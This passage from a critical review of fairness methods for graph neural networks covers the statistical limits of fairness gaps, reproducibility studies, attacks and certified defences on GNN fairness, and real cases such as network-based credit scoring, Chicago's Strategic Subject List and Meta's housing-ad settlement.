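Such high approval rates limit how large ΔSP can be. If a model rejects a share $r$ of all applicants and the smaller group makes up a share $g$, ΔSP is at most $r/g$, which it reaches when everyone rejected belongs to the smaller group. With 1% rejected and a smaller group of 31%, the maximum is about three points. FairMIB's ΔSP of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat men and women if a lender had to reject 30% of applicants.

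The same problem affects Credit Defaulter, where approving everyone gives an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6%. The five methods with the smallest ΔSP in Liu and colleagues' table had accuracies of 77.3% to 78.6% and F1 scores of 85.8% to 87.8%. In Sasaki's main table, where the F1 and AUC labels appear to be swapped, every method that finished on this dataset had an accuracy of 78.0% to 78.6% and an F1 of about 87.5%. FairDrop had the smallest ΔSP there, 1.4 points, but its AUC was only 53%.

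*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* includes a measure that compares how well a model predicts for each group, which can expose a constant classifier. On German Credit, a model that approved everyone would be right for 72% of the larger gender group and 65% of the smaller one, an accuracy gap of over seven points. FairVGNN had a ΔSP of only 3.1 points on this dataset but a gap of 17.1 points on this measure.

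### High false positive rates

*FairGSE* makes a similar criticism using the false positive rate (FPR). On Credit Defaulter, this is the share of future defaulters a lender would approve. The table includes DAB-GNN and FairGP, two fairness methods from 2025.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 11.5 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 |
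| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| Approve everyone | 77.9 | 100 | 0 |

The methods with the smallest gaps approve most of the people who would default. FairSIN approves nearly everyone, but the paper reverses the labels and describes it as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters. The paper reports that 78% of labels are positive, which is the share of clients who did not default, so a positive label means no default. A lender using FairSIN would therefore make bad loans rather than refuse customers without reason.

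FairGSE learns a weight for each existing edge. Its training raises structural entropy, which is higher when edges between different groups carry more of the total weight and when people have more equal numbers of ties. Another training term keeps the learned representations close to those from the original graph. On Credit Defaulter, the models' accuracies and false positive rates suggest that FairGSE approved about 71% of clients and the plain GCN about 74%. A higher approval rate therefore can't explain why FairGSE's ΔSP was nearly ten points lower.

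The theory adds little to this result. It states that

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \sqrt{2(H_{max} - H)},$$

where $H$ is the structural entropy. For $n$ people, $H$ can never exceed $\log_2 n$, but the printed $H_{max}$ is higher than that by 0.43 on Credit Defaulter. The limit therefore can't fall below 93 percentage points there, however well FairGSE works.

The paper's headline figure, a 39% lower FPR than other fairness methods, should also be read with caution. It matches a comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where FairVGNN had an FPR of 30.4% and the paper's method had 18.5%. But FairGP already had an FPR of 19.0% on the same graph.

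### How large a gap can chance produce?

Even a perfectly fair model will usually have some ΔSP in a finite test. Suppose it approves each person with probability $a$, whatever their group, and the test contains $n_0$ people from one group and $n_1$ from the other. The average ΔSP is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{a(1-a)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}.$$

German Credit's test set appears to contain 250 clients. *FairGSE* doesn't use German Credit, but it describes the usual split as 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. The single-run accuracies in Qian and colleagues' paper, such as 69.2%, 61.6% and 72.0%, are all multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which is the effect of one client in a test set of 250.

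The smaller gender group makes up 31% of the data, or about 78 of the 250 clients. If a fair model approves 80% of clients, the standard error of the gap between the two groups' approval rates is 5.5 points, and the average ΔSP is 4.4 points.

| Dataset and approval rate | People in the test | Average ΔSP of a fair model |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 80% | 250 | 4.4 |
| German Credit, 95% | 250 | 2.4 |
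| German Credit, 99% | 250 | 1.1 |
| Credit Defaulter, 80% | 7,500 | 1.3 |

The plain GCN's gap of more than 30 points on German Credit is far too large to be chance. But most of the corrected models have gaps no larger than a fair model would show by chance, so we can't tell from these figures which of them is fairest. ΔEO is noisier still because it counts only applicants who are good credit risks. A fair model that approves 80% of them would have an average ΔEO of about five points by chance alone.

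Papers usually average three to five runs, which doesn't remove this error. If the runs use the same test clients and differ only in the random seed for training, whatever is unusual about those 250 people affects every run. The reported standard deviation then measures how much the result varies with the seed, but not how much it would change with other clients.

Using a new split for each run has limited benefit because ΔSP is an absolute value. If a fair model favours men by four points in some splits and women by four in the others, its average ΔSP is four, however many splits the researchers use. Averaging the signed differences would let these errors cancel, but some error would remain because all the splits come from the same 1,000 clients. Even a test on all 1,000 would give a fair model a ΔSP of about 2.2 points on average.

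Links between test clients can increase the noise. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but a GNN uses overlapping neighbours for connected people, so it tends to approve or reject them together. If the test clients fall into clusters of ten, each from a single group, and the decisions within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. This raises the average ΔSP of a fair model from 4.4 to about 7.3 points. Clusters that mix the groups would add less, because a shared error would move both approval rates in the same direction.

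### Repeating Graphair

Ling and colleagues introduced Graphair in 2022. It learns to hide features and change edges in a copy of a graph so that an adversary can't identify people's groups, while keeping the copy close to the original. Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the results in *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*.

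| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repeated | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 69.4 | 68.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 | 65.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-z | 68.2 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Nijdam and colleagues reproduced the small gaps, but with lower accuracy on Pokec, so they consider the claim that Graphair consistently beats other methods only partly reproduced. They needed help from the original team, who supplied missing settings and fixed a bug in the code. The original team also recommended training for 10,000 epochs on Pokec, although their paper had reported 500.

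The study confirmed that changing features and changing edges both contribute. On Pokec-z, leaving the edges unchanged raised accuracy to 69.3% but also raised ΔSP to 6.6 points. However, the study copied the competitors' results from the original paper, so it isn't a common test of different methods. It also reports the best outcome from a search over 27 combinations of settings, which favours lucky results if the settings were chosen using the test data.

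Nijdam and colleagues then applied Graphair to link prediction on citation networks. Their most striking result can't be right under their own definitions. On CiteSeer, they report a gap of 40.5 points between the predicted link rates for same-topic and cross-topic pairs, but only 2.9 points between the highest and lowest rates for any combination of topics. The first gap can't be larger than the second, because the same-topic and cross-topic rates are averages over those combinations.

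### What a sound comparison would report

A sound comparison would set one rule before testing for choosing which version of each model to report, including the plain GCN. Otherwise a fairness method can get credit for a search that would have helped the plain GCN too. The comparison would also include an MLP, undersampling, the constant classifier and a simple method that corrects decisions after the model has made them, such as Merchant and Castillo's PostProcess.

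Each result needs an approval rate, an AUC and a false positive rate beside the two fairness gaps. Better still, researchers could set every model's cutoff so that it approves the same share of people, say 70% on German Credit. No method could then narrow its gap by approving everyone. They could also report which group each gap favours, how many people from each group were in the test, and a margin of error that allows for connections between people.

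Some datasets are too small for the comparisons researchers want to make. A fair model that approves 80% of clients would need about 4,800 test clients, with German Credit's mix of groups, for its average ΔSP to fall below one point. The whole dataset has 1,000 clients. Pokec-z is larger, but with about 3,400 test users, a fair model that makes positive predictions half the time would still have an average ΔSP of about 1.4 points by chance. That test set is large enough to confirm a drop of nine points, but not to rank methods whose ΔSP values are all below two.

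## Does a fair result survive missing data and a changed graph?

Most of the tests so far gave the method each person's group, drew the training and test data from the same graph, and assumed that nobody had tampered with that graph. A lender or platform often can't rely on any of these conditions.

### Training without group labels

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, US creditors have to treat groups fairly without collecting applicants' race, religion or sex, and only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. FairGNN's estimator still needs to learn from some people whose group is known. Several newer methods use fewer group labels or none, but each relies on an assumption instead.

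*Fair GNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers the missing attribute. A first neural network fits a hidden variable that explains people's features and edges as well as possible, with a penalty on any relation between that variable and the label. A second network splits each person's representation into parts, finds the part that best predicts the inferred group, and masks the group information in it. It also penalises the covariance between the inferred group and the prediction, as FairGNN does.

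This assumes that the hidden variable is the attribute people care about. That is plausible for region on Pokec, where about 95% of friendships stay within a region, but nothing in the training steers the network towards region rather than, say, age.

The penalty on the label adds a second assumption, that the real groups don't differ in their labels. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay and 40 of 100 in group B. If the inferred group has no relation to repayment, it must be wrong for at least 20 people. The table shows one such case, with a model that approves exactly the people who would repay.

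| True group | Inferred group | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50 | 40 |
| A | B | 10 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 10 |
| B | B | 40 | 50 |

Half of each inferred group gets a loan, so the covariance is zero even though the true ΔSP is 20 points, a mismatch like the one in the FairGNN example.

In *FairGE*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) object that inferring an attribute people have withheld invades their privacy. Their method is for graph transformers, models in which a person's representation can draw on the whole graph. It fills in every missing value with zero and describes the network's structure by the leading eigenvectors of the edge matrix, the patterns that last longest when each person's value is repeatedly replaced by the sum of their neighbours' values.

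The FairGE paper proves that, after repeated summing over neighbours, the attribute with its gaps filled by zeros points in the same direction as the complete one. But repeated summing pulls almost any starting values towards the same pattern. The theorem would hold equally if the gaps were filled with ones, so it doesn't show that zeros preserve anything about the missing people. Zero is also the code for one of the two groups, so FairGE in effect records everyone who withheld their group as a member of that group. In the published tests, 10% to 60% of the group labels were missing, so the model still had at least 40% of them.

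*Grad2Fair* trains without any group labels, known or inferred. A first model trains briefly on everyone and then only on the half of people whose labels it predicts most confidently, which should make it rely on shortcuts that work for the majority. For each person this model misclassifies, a gradient measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in that person's features. A second model then trains on everyone, giving misclassified people with large gradients up to 21 times the normal weight.

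This assumes that these people come mostly from the disadvantaged group. On seven artificial networks, the difference between the groups' average gradients correlated with ΔSP at 0.93. The two groups' gradients barely overlapped on German Credit but overlapped completely on Pokec-z, so the assumption is weakest on the real friendships. The theory adds little support because it assumes that the weighted training steps favour people who don't fit the shortcuts, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Such people also need not belong to any one social group.

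Removing the first stage made the results fairer in most cases, and the reported figures for Credit Defaulter and Pokec-n come from runs without it. Discovering this requires knowing people's groups, so a lender without group labels couldn't make the same choice.

The table compares each method with a plain GCN, except in the last row, where both use GIN.

| Method | Dataset | Edges | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, method | ΔSP, plain | ΔSP, method |
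|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairGNN-WOD | Credit Defaulter | Similar records | 78.1 | 75.4 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| fairGNN-WOD | Pokec-z | Friendships | 69.9 (AUC) | 70.3 (AUC) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| fairGNN-WOD | Pokec-n | Friendships | 68.9 (AUC) | 69.1 (AUC) | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| FairGE, 30% missing | Credit Defaulter | Similar records | 75.4 | 77.7 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| FairGE, 30% missing | AMiner-S | Co-authorships | 83.1 | 87.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
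| Grad2Fair | Credit Defaulter | Similar records | 73.8 | 75.0 | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| Grad2Fair | Pokec-n | Friendships | 68.6 | 67.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Grad2Fair | Pokec-z | Friendships | 68.3 | 66.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

All three methods have weak results on Credit Defaulter. Judging by its accuracy and F1, fairGNN-WOD approved nearly every client, including almost all who would default. FairGE's accuracy stayed between 77.1% and 78.2% at every level of missing data, which is about the accuracy of approving everyone. Grad2Fair seems to have raised the approval rate from about 69% to 80%, and its ΔSP had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over five runs, almost as large as the mean.

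The graphs with real ties give better evidence. On both Pokec graphs, fairGNN-WOD narrowed the gap by about five points without losing AUC. The paper attributes this to an inferred attribute that correlates highly with the true one, but doesn't report how often the inferred region was right. FairGE was both fairer and more accurate than the GCN on AMiner-S. Grad2Fair's gains on Pokec are about two points, close to what chance can produce.

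### People with no profile at all

Guo, Chu and Li designed FairAC for networks in which some people's profiles are missing entirely. It builds a substitute for each missing profile from the profiles of that person's neighbours, while an adversarial model is trained to detect group membership in the result. FairAC still needs group labels for some of the people who do have profiles.

*Reproducibility study of Fair AC* (de Jong, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments with 30% of profiles missing and confirmed the main claims. Fair AC's ΔSP was 0.6 points on Pokec-z and 0.1 on Pokec-n, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 for a GCN of similar accuracy. Fair AC's gaps are smaller than a perfectly fair model would usually show by chance. Like FairGNN's code, the study chose among model versions that met a minimum accuracy and AUC, and it may have made that choice using the same people it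 tested them on. The adversary's contribution is also unclear at this level of missing data, because ΔSP on Pokec-z was slightly lower without it.

The study's most informative result came from changing the sensitive attribute on Pokec-z from region to age, with users divided into those under 21 and the rest.

| Minimum accuracy required | Method | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GCN | 64.9 | 24.7 | 20.6 |
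| 65% | FairGNN | 65.8 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 65% | FairAC | 65.8 | 27.5 | 19.9 |
| 60% | FairAC | 61.3 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 50% | FairAC | 53.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both fairness methods had a larger ΔSP than the GCN at the usual threshold. The gap disappeared only when the model could barely rank users, with an AUC of 54%. De Jong and colleagues explain that age is important for predicting someone's field of work. Success with region is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for an attribute closely tied to the label.

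They also report almost perfect fairness for every method on Bail, a similarity graph. The plain GCN was 62.4% accurate there, exactly the share of the more common label, so it probably predicted that label for everyone.

### Guessing what people chose not to disclose

Inferring a hidden attribute from someone's friends discloses that attribute, even when the purpose is fairness. Suppose a random tenth of users on a network like Pokec-z state their region, and everyone has 18 friends. About 85% of the users who don't state theirs would have at least one friend who does, and guessing that they live in the same region as that friend would be right about 95% of the time. A user who hides her region can't prevent this, because the information comes from other people.

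To reduce bias, fairGNN-WOD infers and records every person's group. A company could later use that record for something else or lose control of it. FairGE and Grad2Fair don't create such a record. But Grad2Fair works only to the extent that gradients reveal group membership, so someone who saw its weights might be able to guess some people's groups.

Inferred groups are also unreliable for checking the outcome. If two groups are the same size, the inference is right for 80% of each, and its errors are unrelated to the decisions, then a true gap of 10 points will look like 6. When the errors depend on the decisions, as in the repayment example, the measured gap can be wrong by any amount.

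A trusted third party could hold the group labels and test the model, so the lender never sees them. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists the drawbacks. Voluntary collection needs a high response rate, some people won't trust the third party either, and sharing data with another organisation increases the risk of a leak. The lender also can't check the labels. Still, this seems better than guessing the labels, since people can at least choose whether to provide them.

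### A model moved to another region's graph

A model can be fair on one graph because two effects happen to cancel there. Suppose a feature's average is 0.20 higher in group A than in group B, and a model trained with a fairness penalty scores people by their own value minus 1.11 times their neighbours' average. A lender trains the model in a region where 95% of ties are within groups, then uses it in one where only 60% are.

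| | Ties within groups | Gap in own feature | Gap in neighbours' average | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | 95% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| New region | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Only the connections between people have changed, not the people themselves or the model, yet most of the original gap comes back. Loveland and Koutra found a milder version of this effect within single networks, where gaps often grew when the test users had unusual neighbourhoods.

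*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem with a method called FatraGNN. The method trains a generator to produce many artificial graphs that are strongly biased and differ from the training graph. It then trains the classifier to represent each group in those graphs much as it does in the original. This should help if the new region's graph resembles one of the artificial ones, but a lender can't know in advance whether it will.

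Pokec-z and Pokec-n come from different provinces, so training on one and testing on the other would be a natural experiment with real friendships. The test would be easy in one respect, because the two networks are about equally segregated. It would also be odd, because the groups are regions within each province, so neither group in the first graph exists in the second.

### New accounts and other people's results

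Someone can change a GNN's prediction about a person without touching her data, by giving her new neighbours. This doesn't work on a trained MLP, which uses only the person's own data. Suppose a platform approves users whose friends have an average score of at least 0.5. Ana has four friends with an average of 0.6. If she gains a fifth friend with a score of zero, the average falls to 0.48 and the platform rejects her. If this happens more often in one group than in the other, a gap in approval rates opens between them, even though no one's own data has changed.

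Zihan Luo and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone could deliberately make a GNN's predictions less fair by adding artificial nodes to the graph. Their Node Injection-based Fairness Attack (NIFA) leaves the GNN's overall performance about the same, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

In *Reassessing Fairness*, Figge, Gunneweg and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on the NIFA attack on several datasets. They confirmed that NIFA consistently increases both ΔSP and ΔEO on standard GNNs without reducing their usefulness. They could only partly confirm that it outperforms earlier attacks, because they had trouble reproducing those attacks. NIFA also worked when the sensitive attribute had more than two values, but its effect was more sensitive in graphs with mixed or very high homophily.

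This kind of interference makes sense on a social network, where anyone can open an account, but it has no direct counterpart in the three similarity graphs. The nearest equivalent is a new application, which can change the edges between existing clients. For example, if the similarity cutoff is 80% of the highest value in the table, two new clients with identical records have a similarity of 1 and raise the cutoff to 0.8. Some existing clients would then lose edges even though their own records hadn't changed.

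### What a certificate guarantees

Defences that work against known attacks may fail against new ones. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes ELEGANT, which aims to prove that no attack below a certain size can push a fairness gap above a chosen limit. It works with any trained GNN without retraining.

The proof relies on random noise. ELEGANT makes many copies of the graph, adds noise to the features of the people an attacker might control, and randomly adds or removes some of their edges. It runs the GNN on every copy and counts how often the gap stays below the ceiling. A small deliberate change alters the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so if a large majority of them pass, a majority must still pass after the attack. For features, the largest change it can rule out is

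$$\epsilon = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the share of copies that pass, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is 0.64 if 90% pass and 1.16 if 99% pass. This is the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), so a limit of 0.64 covers changing one value by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each. Edges are either present or absent, so they need a different calculation and have their own limit.

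More noise extends the protection but can obscure the information the model needs. ELEGANT estimates $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Running the GNN on so many copies also takes computing time.

The guarantee concerns the majority of noisy copies, but a lender needs one set of decisions. ELEGANT therefore uses the predictions with the smallest gap among the copies that pass. To measure that gap as ΔSP, the lender must know which group each person belongs to. For ΔEO, it must also know who will repay, which it can't know when it decides.

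Dong and colleagues tested ELEGANT only on the three similarity graphs, where they could certify about 90% to 99% of randomly drawn test sets. The table shows their results for a GCN.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, ELEGANT | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, ELEGANT | Test sets certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 59.6 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 3.5 | 96% |
| Bail | 90.5 | 89.6 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 96% |
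| Credit Defaulter | 65.8 | 65.2 | 11.1 | 7.3 | 93% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but both lending models started well below the 70% and 78% accuracy that approving everyone would achieve. The smaller gaps result partly from choosing the fairest of many noisy outcomes, as the researchers suggest.

The ceiling can also be very high. In tests with actual attacks on German Credit, it was 50% above the unprotected GCN's gap. For the ΔSP of 37.4 points in the table, the same rule would put the ceiling at about 56 points. The certificate held for attacks with up to four edge changes. The largest attack, with eight, exceeded the certified limits, but the gap still stayed below the ceiling.

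A limit of four changed edges means little on these graphs. In German Credit, the lender computes edges from clients' records, so a client could change her neighbours only by changing her own record. Since the average client has about 43 neighbours, one altered application could change dozens of edges. A limit on changed friendships would be more meaningful on a social network, but ELEGANT's certificate covers only changes to people already in the graph, and NIFA adds new people.

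## What is known about lending, justice and platforms that use real ties?

Pokec records real friendships, but predictions about its users don't decide who gets a loan or goes to jail. A bank's payment records, Chicago's arrest records and Facebook's advertising tools are more closely tied to the decisions that worry people. Most of the studies and legal cases about these sources argued that a gap between groups was likely but didn't measure one.

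### Paying someone who defaults

Tobback and Martens (2019), in *Retail credit scoring using fine-grained payment data*, studied 183 million payments by 2.6 million customers of a large European bank. Every customer had a loan in good standing at the end of 2014, and the task was to predict who would default in 2015. In their main network, two customers share an edge if one paid the other between August and December 2014.

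Their model doesn't need a neural network. It averages the outcomes of a customer's contacts:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j + 2\mu}{\sum_j w_{ij} + 2}.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of months in which customers $i$ and $j$ made a payment to each other, $y_j$ is 1 if $j$ defaulted and 0 if not, and $\mu$ is the overall default rate, about 0.8%. The terms with a 2 pull the score towards that rate when there are few payments.

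| Ana's contacts | Ana's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| One, in one month, who didn't default | 0.5% |
| One, in one month, who defaulted | 34% |
| One, in all five months, who defaulted | 72% |
| Ten, in one month each, one of whom defaulted | 8% |

Among customers with at least one contact who defaulted, 52% also defaulted, compared with 0.8% of all customers. In the 1% of customers with the worst scores, the network model found more than twice as many defaulters as the bank's rating. The rating ranked customers better overall, partly because the network model gives the same score to everyone without contacts. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

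These results overstate what a bank could achieve. The contacts' defaults happened in 2015, the same year as the defaults the model was predicting, so a bank deciding in January couldn't have known about them. Tobback and Martens acknowledge that a test on a later period would have been better, but they didn't have the data. Some of the pairs may be couples who share a household budget or a loan. A lender has a better reason to consider shared finances than a payment to a friend, but the study doesn't separate the two.

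Even if the 52% is taken at face value, a bank relying on it would wrongly suspect many people. Suppose the bank flagged everyone with a defaulted contact, and this caught 40% of defaulters, roughly what the model achieved at its strictest useful cutoff. Out of 100,000 customers, about 770 would default. The bank would flag about 590 people, of whom 310 would default and 280 would not. Nearly half of the people flagged would therefore be reliable borrowers who had dealt with someone who defaulted. Tobback and Martens describe this cutoff as having almost no misclassifications, which is true as a share of all the customers who repay (0.3%).

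A second network links customers who paid, or were paid by, the same shop, employer or other party. It gives less weight to parties that many customers share, such as the tax office. It predicted defaults less well than direct payments did, but adding it to the combined model raised the AUC. In this network, a customer's score depends on strangers who use the same businesses.

Tobback and Martens didn't compare social groups, and they leave the detection of bias to future research. Such bias could arise even if a lender doesn't know anyone's group. Suppose two groups are the same size, 1% of group A and 2% of group B default, and everyone has ten contacts, nine of them in their own group. If contacts default independently of each other, 10.5% of the reliable borrowers in A have a contact who defaults, compared with 17.5% in B. A lender who rejected anyone with such a contact would therefore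 turn away a larger share of B's reliable borrowers. If people mixed at random, the figure would be 14% in both groups.

### Dropping friends to protect a score

Tobback and Martens warn that customers who know a bank scores them by their payments might avoid dealing with poorer people. Wei and colleagues modelled the consequences of this kind of behaviour for credit scoring that uses friends' signals. People in the model value both friendship and a good score, so they turn down some potential friends who are less creditworthy than they are. A friendship forms only if both people agree to it.

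Write $\lambda$ for how selective people are, with $\lambda = 1$ if they ignore their scores. The average number of friends falls from $N$ to $N/\sqrt{\lambda}$, but the remaining friends are more alike, so each one tells the lender more. The average precision of a score, which is one divided by the variance of its error, is

$$c + \frac{c\sqrt{\lambda}}{c+\lambda}\,N,$$

where $c$ is the precision of the lender's signal about a single person. The table shows what happens if $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 2 and people start with ten friends on average.

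| Precision of each signal | Friends before | Friends after | Precision of score before | Precision of score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |

When signals are noisy, the lender needs to average over many of a borrower's friends, so losing some makes scores less accurate. Having more similar friends matters more when signals are precise. In both cases, society splits into smaller and more uniform circles.

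In another version of the model, people are either good or bad risks. The bad risks avoid each other too, because a friendship between them makes both look worse. Yet they benefit if others like them are somewhat selective, since a friend with a bad signal then counts less against them. If everyone becomes too selective, they end up with few friends, which becomes a bad sign.

The paper also describes possible benefits. Immigrants, recent graduates and others without a credit history could show through their contacts that they are reliable, and friends' good standing might motivate people to improve their own. But the paper is theoretical and has no data on borrowers, so it can't show which effect is larger. Its concern about race and sex is also theoretical. If a protected trait is correlated with creditworthiness, and people befriend others who share it, a score based on friends could disadvantage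 a whole group.

### Arrested together in Chicago

The Chicago police used ties between people to decide whom to watch. Their Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, evaluated the list's first version. That version used only two inputs: how many of a person's co-arrestees (people arrested alongside them) had later become homicide victims, and how many of the co-arrestees' own co-arrestees had.

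In March 2013, the department put 426 people on the list. The next table shows what happened over the following year to them and to others with arrest records.

| People | Number | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to a past victim but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrest record but no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |

People with a link were about 12 times as likely to be killed as other people with arrest records. But homicide is so rare that more than 99% of those on the list survived the year. Of the city's 405 homicide victims, 338 had no link, including 85 without a criminal record.

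People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were left off, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only nine arrests, so the true effect could be much smaller. District commanders had little guidance on how to help people on the list, and most told officers to make contact with them. The department told the researchers that officers also looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which could explain the extra arrests.

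African Americans made up 77% of the list and 78% of the linked people who weren't on it, so choosing 426 people from this pool hardly changed its racial mix. Saunders and colleagues don't give the African American share among everyone with an arrest record, which would show whether the links themselves had changed the mix. They also don't compare how accurate the predictions were for different races.

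A co-arrest also differs from a friendship because the police help to create it. If officers stop groups of young men more often in one neighbourhood than in another, men in the first will have more edges for the same behaviour. A model can't correct for this using the arrest records alone.

According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version no longer used co-arrests, the network input, although the training material for commanders still described them as part of the model. The public copy of the data, City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, shows eight inputs, such as age at latest arrest and number of times shot. All eight describe the person being scored, and none is race or sex. Criticism of the later list is therefore mostly about a score based on arrests rather than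 ties.

By then the department was scoring everyone arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people. The inspector general found serious problems:

- The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.
- The models counted arrests that never led to a conviction, and people whom police contacted because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again.
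- Gunshot victims who had never been arrested got no score, although the models were supposed to identify likely victims.
- All sworn officers could see the scores, and some misunderstood them. One commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, while the department's own data listed 16% as confirmed members.

The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. It had no plan for running the model without the grant and had never received the model from the university that built it. The advisory doesn't cite a finding of racial bias as a reason for the closure. It says the racial mix of people with scores matched that of arrests, while the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said the databases disproportionately held people of colour. Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the scores were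 wrong more often for one group.

### Audiences that resemble existing customers

Platforms decide which users see an advert, as well as which users see each other, as in the Instagram study. Facebook offered advertisers a tool called Lookalike Audience, and later Special Ad Audience. An advertiser supplied a group of people, such as existing customers, and an algorithm found other users who resembled them. On 21 June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the tool's use in housing adverts. It alleged that the algorithm could take race, religion and sex into account, as RISMedia's *DOJ Reaches Settlement With Facebook Parent Over Alleged Fair Housing Violation* (2022) reports. Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022) describes the case as the department's first lawsuit over algorithmic discrimination under the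 Fair Housing Act.

The links in this case are more like the similarity edges in German Credit than friendships, but they can still pass on a group imbalance. Suppose 90% of a landlord's current tenants belong to group A, which makes up half the platform's users. If the user most similar to each tenant belongs to the same group as that tenant 80% of the time, 74% of the new audience will be in A. The landlord doesn't have to mention group membership for this to happen, and an algorithm without access to group membership could produce the same result from related features.

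The department also alleged disparate impact, meaning that the system affected groups differently whether or not anyone intended it to. Meta settled, so the allegations never went to trial. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, and stopped using the tool for housing adverts. It also had to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits.

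Meta then built the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to reduce differences in race, ethnicity and sex between the audience an advertiser chose and the people who see the advert. Meta and the Justice Department later agreed on targets for the system, and the department said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

The system compares the people who see an advert with the audience the advertiser chose, so it can't correct an imbalance in that audience. If 80% of the chosen audience is in group A, and 80% of the people who see the advert are too, there is no difference to reduce. Like a low NDKL in link recommendation, a good result means that the algorithm preserved the mix it started with. The settlement addresses the starting mix separately, by limiting targeting options.

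### How the law treats scores based on contacts

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, colour, religion, national origin or age. Friends and payment partners aren't on that list, so a lender that scored people by their contacts could say it never used a protected trait. The dispute would then be about whether unequal effects are enough to break the law. Wei and colleagues raise this possibility but don't identify a case that settled the question. The Meta case doesn't settle it either, because it concerned housing adverts under a different Act and ended without a ruling.

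The EU's consumer credit directive excludes social networks as an external source of data. A bank's own payment records aren't a social network in the ordinary sense, so the directive probably wouldn't stop a bank from using a model like Tobback and Martens'. They note that it is a separate question whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would allow it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows most systems that assess people's creditworthiness but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as checking training data for bias. It bans some kinds of social scoring, including scores that lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A lender who marked someone down for their online friendships might fall under that ban, depending on how closely a court thought the friendships were related to lending.

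Many countries also require lenders to explain why they refused a loan, which is awkward when the reason is the customer's connection to someone else. One method finds the smallest set of payments that, if removed, would have led the model to approve the customer. If that set is a single payment to Carl, the customer can infer that Carl has probably defaulted. Tobback and Martens say that banks wouldn't give customers such explanations, only a general statement that credit scoring was one of the factors. That protects Carl, but the customer doesn't know the bank used her tie to him, so she can't challenge it.

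### What the research datasets lack

The next table compares these records with the standard research datasets.

| Data | Ties between people | Outcome | Group membership | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | Payments | Loan default | Not used in the study | No |
| Chicago records used by RAND | Arrests together | Homicides and shootings | Race and sex | No |
| Chicago's published list | None | Risk score | Race and sex | Yes |
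| Pokec-z and Pokec-n | Friendships | Field of work | Region | Yes |
| German Credit, Bail, Credit Defaulter | None recorded | Repayment or crime | Sex, race or age | Yes |

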